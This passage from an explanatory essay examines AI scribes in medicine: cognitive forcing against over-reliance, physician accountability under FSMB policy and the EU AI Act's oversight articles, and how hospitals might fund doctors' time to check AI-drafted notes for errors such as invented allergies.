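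Cognitive forcing also takes time. Participants who answered first made 80 classifications instead of 40, and Schlicker and colleagues expect the method to lengthen diagnosis in practice. If each forced answer took 30 seconds, 40 a day would add 20 minutes to a doctor's work. People may also dislike it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance among members of the public more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A hospital that chose software based on its users' preferences could therefore end up with the least protective version.

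If clinicians had to write their own complete version before seeing an AI scribe's draft, they would be writing the whole note themselves, and the scribe would have no benefit. Requiring them to answer first is only practical for a few important facts, such as whether the patient has drug allergies.

### Who answers for an error?

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the US boards that license and discipline doctors. Its policies guide these boards but do not bind them. Ashoo quotes its April 2024 policy: "The physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI". The federation wants physicians held accountable for any harm that results. It accepts that a physician may be unable to explain how a complex system reached a recommendation, but still expects the physician to interpret the output and justify the decision.

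As Ashoo points out, this position fits how medicine already works, since doctors answer for decisions based on laboratory tests and guidelines that other people produced. The comparison is weaker for an AI scribe, because laboratories routinely monitor the quality of their tests, while a doctor may not know how often the scribe adds a made-up allergy to the note.

The European Union's AI Act puts more of the responsibility on developers and hospitals. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable those people to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

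These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as triage of emergency patients, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An AI scribe that only writes up conversations may fall outside both groups, depending on whether the law treats it as a medical device. If it falls outside both, Article 14 would not cover the cough note.

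Awareness is also a weak requirement, since flawed advice still misled the trained physicians in Qazi's later trial. A developer might try to satisfy the rule with a banner about automation bias, which doctors would soon click past. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a precedent in EU data protection law, where biobanks subject to the same provisions adopted different consent practices. Some data protection officers misunderstood the law and demanded consent that it did not require.

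### Responsibility without time

The best argument for accountability is that checking takes the doctor's time, while a missed error mostly harms the patient. A doctor who may face discipline for an error has more to lose from missing it, and so has a stronger reason to check.

Accountability doesn't change the chance that a clinician who checks will find the error. In the study Ashoo describes, junior clinicians found no more hallucinations when the clinical stakes were higher. The stakes were for simulated patients, not the clinicians' own careers, but the result suggests that caring more may not be enough to catch more errors.

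Accountability also doesn't give a doctor more time. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day, each note has 20 lines, and checking a line properly takes two minutes. Checking all 400 lines would take more than 13 hours. In one hour, the doctor could check only 30. The threat of discipline may help the doctor choose the right 30, but the doctor can't check many more without working into the evening. If an invented allergy in one of the other 370 lines harms a patient, the doctor can be blamed under the rule, but the rule didn't make the error any easier to catch. *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care*, a qualitative study, warns that clinicians may not keep to the principle of professional oversight in fast-paced settings.

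Holding doctors accountable could plausibly give hospitals a reason to provide the time and tools for checking, if the hospital also pays for errors or if doctors refuse to use an AI scribe without that support. The incentive is much weaker if only the doctor faces discipline, because the hospital keeps the savings from the scribe while the doctor carries the risk.

Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest sharing accountability with hospitals and developers, who are better placed to find faults that appear only across many cases. For example, a doctor might see an invented allergy line and delete it, while a hospital could compare thousands of notes with their recordings and discover that the scribe adds the line whenever nobody mentions allergies.

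In Liu and Wu's experiment, physicians who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers became more overconfident. A hospital might avoid this by assigning separate tasks instead of sharing blame. The doctor would be responsible for checking allergies, doses and diagnoses, and the hospital for measuring the scribe's error rate, keeping recordings available and giving doctors enough time to use them.

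The time for checking has to come out of the time the scribe saves. If the scribe saves four minutes of writing on each of 20 notes, the hospital gains 80 minutes of a doctor's day. If the hospital filled all 80 minutes with appointments, the doctor would have a duty to check but no time set aside for it. If it kept half of them free, the doctor could make one two-minute check in every note and still finish 40 minutes earlier.
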